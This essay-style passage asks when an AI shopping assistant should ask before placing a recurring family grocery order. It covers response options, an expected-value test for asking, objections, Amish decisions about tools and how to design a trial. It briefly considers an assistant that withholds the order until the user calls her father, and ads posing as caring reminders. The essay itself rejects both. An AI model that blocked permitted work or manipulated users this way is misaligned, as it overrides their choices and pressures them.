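In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) of Google DeepMind describe the grocery problem more closely, although they were thinking mainly of AI agents that pass work to one another. They borrow the term "zone of indifference" from research on organisations, where it means the range of instructions that someone carries out without thinking critically about them. For current AI systems, they argue, the zone includes any request that doesn't trigger a hard violation of safety filters or system instructions. They want designers to add "dynamic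 cognitive friction", so that an agent queries a request that is technically safe but ambiguous in its context.

They also list characteristics of tasks that should affect how people delegate them. One is reversibility. The daughter can return the wrong biscuits, and she can ring her father next week. But after a year of silence she may find it awkward to start again, so a series of reversible orders can have an effect that is harder to reverse. Another is contextuality, or how much background a task requires. Tasks that need more background expose more private information, which is a reason for the assistant to ask a simple question instead of investigating the family.

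Earlier work on appropriate relationships with AI assistants mostly concerned the bond between user and assistant. In *The Code That Binds Us* (2024), Manzini, Keeling and colleagues used values such as flourishing, autonomy and care to judge when such a bond is appropriate. They warned that it could exploit emotional dependence or limit a person's development. The daughter has no bond with her shopping assistant, so the assistant could meet their standards and still displace the call.

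### Five ways to handle the order

Suppose the daughter asks the assistant for the first time to order her father's groceries. It can see his past orders and their delivery address, which is different from hers.

The assistant could just place the order, as she asked. That is the right response if she has wanted for years to stop discussing the order over the phone. But if she hasn't thought about the calls, they may stop without anyone having decided to end them.

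The assistant could ask once and remember the answer, but the wording matters. "Would you like to keep talking to your father?" sounds like an accusation, and few people would feel free to say no. "Shall I repeat his last order, or do you want to check with him first?" is something any careful shopper might ask, and it reminds her that she would normally ring him. This second question is less reliable, though, because she may tell the assistant to repeat the order while thinking only about the food.

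The assistant could fill the basket and leave the daughter to ring her father. They would go through the draft order together and have more of the half hour left for everything else. This is close to what Himmelweit describes, where technology does the ancillary work and people keep the time together. If the assistant refused to send the order until she had rung, it would be using her father's dinner to pressure her into calling. Letting her send the draft with one tap avoids that, and in effect asks her each week whether she wants to ring first.

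If the daughter asks for advice instead, the assistant could suggest someone to ask. For example, if she wants to fix a dripping tap and has mentioned that her father fitted it, the assistant could give her the instructions and add that he might know this tap. Withholding the instructions would achieve little, since she could find them elsewhere. Chow and colleagues discuss the "help-seeker's dilemma", in which people weigh the help they would get against the embarrassment of admitting that they need it. Suggesting a person doesn't remove that embarrassment, and it may lead to an unwelcome call to someone who is busy. The suggestion makes most sense when the assistant has some evidence that the other person likes to be asked.

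The daughter could also set a rule, such as "I ring Dad on Sundays before we order." She may not think of it in time, so a developer could ask her once, when she connects her shopping account, whether she does any of these jobs for or with someone and wants to stay involved. This question would cover birthday cards and visits as well as groceries, but she would probably answer with whatever came to mind that day.

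### When a question is worth asking

A simple test is to ask only if the loss that the question would be expected to prevent is greater than the cost of asking it:

p × L > c

p is the chance that the task matters in a way the assistant would miss without asking, L is what the person would lose as a result, and c is the burden of the question on the person. In the constructed example, a daughter who values the call at 6 points loses 3 points by skipping it for a week. Her time is worth 0.1 points a minute, so c is 0.1 for a question that takes her a minute to read and answer.

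with a 2% chance: 0.02 × 3 = 0.06, so the assistant shouldn't ask

with a 40% chance: 0.40 × 3 = 1.2, so it should

The break-even point is 0.1 ÷ 3, or about 3.3%. Restocking her own toilet paper probably falls below this. An order that she has placed for another household every Sunday for years, and that changes from week to week, could be well above it. Nobody has measured how often either kind of task matters, so these are guesses.

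The calculation changes if the assistant remembers her answer, because one question can then protect many Sundays. Over ten weeks, even a 2% chance gives an expected benefit of 0.02 × 3 × 10 = 0.6, which is six times the burden of asking. The total benefit exceeds that burden by the second week.

An assistant that took this literally would ask once about almost every recurring chore, and at a 2% chance, 98 of every 100 questions would be about tasks that don't matter. The daughter would soon stop reading the questions properly, including the two about tasks that do. If she gave a considered answer only a quarter of the time, the benefit would shrink to a quarter, and the break-even chance for a single week would rise from 3.3% to 13%. She might also have noticed the missing call herself after a few weeks, in which case the question would benefit her less.

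The table uses the same numbers to compare several responses by the daughter's expected points for one Sunday. It assumes that the call is worth either 6 points or nothing to her, and that she knows which when the assistant asks.

| What the assistant does | If there is a 2% chance that she values the call | If there is a 40% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Places the order silently | 9.80 | 9.80 |
| Asks, in the week that it asks | 9.76 | 10.90 |
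| Follows her remembered answer in a later week | 9.86 | 11.00 |
| Holds the order until she has rung | 6.92 | 9.20 |

Holding the order is worse than silence even when there is a 40% chance that she values the call, because it loses 3 points whenever she doesn't. It is better than silence only if the chance is above 50%, and better than asking only if the chance is above about 97%.

These figures leave out the father. If the call is also worth 5 points to him and the designer counts both people equally, missing a call that she values loses 8 points instead of 3, and the break-even chance falls to 1.25%. An assistant that considers recipients should therefore ask a little more often, but only if the person answering also considers them.

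### Objections to asking

Many users would say that their family is none of the software's business. Anthropic and OpenAI partly share this worry. Askell and colleagues list paternalism and moralising among the things people find disrespectful, and OpenAI warns its models against privately deciding what someone really wants. A neutral question leaves the decision with the daughter, whereas holding back the order would not. Silence also has an effect, since it makes it easier for the call to lapse. But the objection does rule out repeated hints and any suggestion that a good daughter would ring.

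There are also reasons to avoid a fixed rule. Askell and colleagues worry that a model trained always to recommend professional help, even when this isn't in the person's interest, might learn that it cares more about protecting itself than about helping. A model that always recommended ringing one's family could learn something similar about itself. People would also learn to ignore the advice.

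Even well-judged questions become tiresome if there are too many. Tomašev and colleagues point out that a person can oversee only so many AI agents before getting tired and making mistakes. A household might soon have separate agents for shopping, travel and messages, each asking the daughter about her father. They could share a record of her answers, but then more software would hold information about him. A monthly limit on the number of these questions she gets would be simpler and would force the designer to choose the most useful ones.

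An assistant could easily misjudge families unlike those in its training data. A son who has groceries delivered to his mother without a word may be tactful in one family and neglectful in another. Some users avoid a parent who was violent, and a cheerful suggestion to ring him could hurt them badly. This is a strong reason to ask about the arrangement ("repeat the order or check first?") instead of assuming that contact is good. Asking doesn't fully solve the problem, because the assistant still has to guess when to ask. Families whose customs it doesn't recognise may get useless questions or none at all.

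The burden would probably fall more on women, because they do most kin work. Federici argues that love can become a reason not to pay for or share this work, and her argument applies to software that reminds women how much it matters. A developer could check that men and women who make the same request get the same question, but women would still answer more questions if they made more of the requests. The assistant could reduce the pressure by including other people in the options, for example by asking whether the daughter or her brother will check with their father this week. It should also accept "neither" without asking for a reason.

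Even a short question takes a lot of effort for some disabled or exhausted users. Someone with severe fatigue may have the energy to shop for her father or to talk to him, but not both, so ordering his food without asking her could leave her enough energy to call him. If the burden of a question is 2 points for her instead of 0.1, the chance that a task matters would have to exceed 67% before it was worth asking about that week. She should be able to turn off all such questions from the start, without having to explain her condition. The assistant should also never delay an order while it waits for an answer, since someone may be relying on the food.

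Commercial interests could lead companies to leave out suggestions that people do a task themselves, or to exploit them. A company that earns more when people delegate more has little reason to make such suggestions. Slaughter and Patel Thompson think the market discourages better models, because people prefer an AI that agrees with them. Askell and colleagues allow a business that deploys Claude to restrict it to the business's core use, so a supermarket's assistant could discuss nothing but shopping. Other companies could use the suggestions to advertise. A florist, for example, could sell flowers with a reminder that would be caring if it came from a brother, such as "Your father hasn't heard from you in three weeks." A developer could make such misuse less likely by banning sponsored content in these suggestions and letting outside researchers check how often the assistant makes them.

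Together, these objections are reasons for assistants to ask rarely and neutrally, and to make the question easy to switch off, but none of them shows that assistants should never ask. They are also strong reasons for assistants not to try to manage their users' relationships.

### How the Amish decide about tools

So far the daughter has made all the decisions alone, although they affect her father too. Old Order Amish communities in North America decide together which technologies to accept. Each church district, usually a few dozen families, has a set of rules called the Ordnung, which its members reaffirm twice a year before communion.

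In *The Riddle of Amish Culture* (1989), the sociologist Donald Kraybill describes how the Amish church in Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, banned telephones from members' homes early in the twentieth century, partly because it worried that calls would replace visits. It later allowed neighbours to share a phone in a small outbuilding, where they could ring a doctor. Someone who had to walk down the lane to use the phone was unlikely to chat on it instead of visiting. The church made a similar compromise over cars. Members may accept lifts but may not own a car, because owning one would make it easier for the community to drift apart.

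The Amish therefore consider how a tool would change the way people deal with one another, and they can accept one use of it while rejecting another. A family could do this on a much smaller scale. The daughter, her brother and their father might agree that the assistant will reorder the heavy staples and the two children will take turns ringing about the rest. This would give the father a say in the arrangement and involve the brother in the task.

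Most families would not want to go much further. An Amish church district can exclude members who break its rules, and men hold the positions of authority. We also can't conclude from the ban that Amish families are closer than they would be with a phone in the kitchen, since many other parts of their lives bring them together. Even in a friendly family discussion, a father who fears being a burden may say he doesn't mind about the calls.

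### Measuring whether it works

As of late 2026, no published trial seems to have compared an assistant that asks about such tasks with one that carries them out silently. Zhao and colleagues compared people who had AI with people who had given it up, and Chow and colleagues used imagined situations at work. A developer could run the trial by randomly assigning users to two versions of the same assistant.

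Zhao and colleagues' surveys of loneliness and social contact would suit the trial, which should last longer than two weeks. In their experiment, people who had given up AI for longer reported feeling more competent and more in control of their lives, but only at a follow-up two weeks after they could use it again. For assistants at work, a developer could reuse the ratings of help-seeking from Chow and colleagues. They found that AI use affected ordinary team members' relationships with coworkers more than it affected managers', so the developer should report results for each group separately.

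General surveys of well-being could miss a real benefit, because most users may have no errand like the Sunday order. As a rule of thumb, a trial needs about 16 ÷ d² people in each group to detect a difference of d standard deviations. An effect of 0.1, about the size Zhao and colleagues found for loneliness, would require 1,600 people per group if everyone answers once. If the question helped only one user in ten by that amount, the average effect would be 0.01 and each group would need 160,000 people. It would be more practical to recruit people who already shop for a relative and ask whether they spoke to that relative this week.

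The developer could check the assistant's guesses by asking users. Among tasks that the assistant thinks have a 40% chance of mattering, about 40% of users should say they want to stay involved. If only 5% do, the assistant is asking too often. Testers could also write pairs of requests that differ in only one detail, such as whether the user usually rings the person first, and see whether the assistant asks about the right request.

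Developers could ask users after three months whether they are glad of how the assistant handled the task. This would come closer to measuring reflective endorsement than the number of calls alone, and an assistant rewarded for more calls might make people feel guilty or invent reasons to ring. Users whose assistant never asked should get the same question, because some of them will have given up a call and be pleased about it.

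The trial should also include the father, if he agrees. Researchers could ask him separately how often he hears from his children and whether he would like that to change. If they surveyed only users, they would count the assistant as a success when his daughter is content, even if he is lonelier than before.
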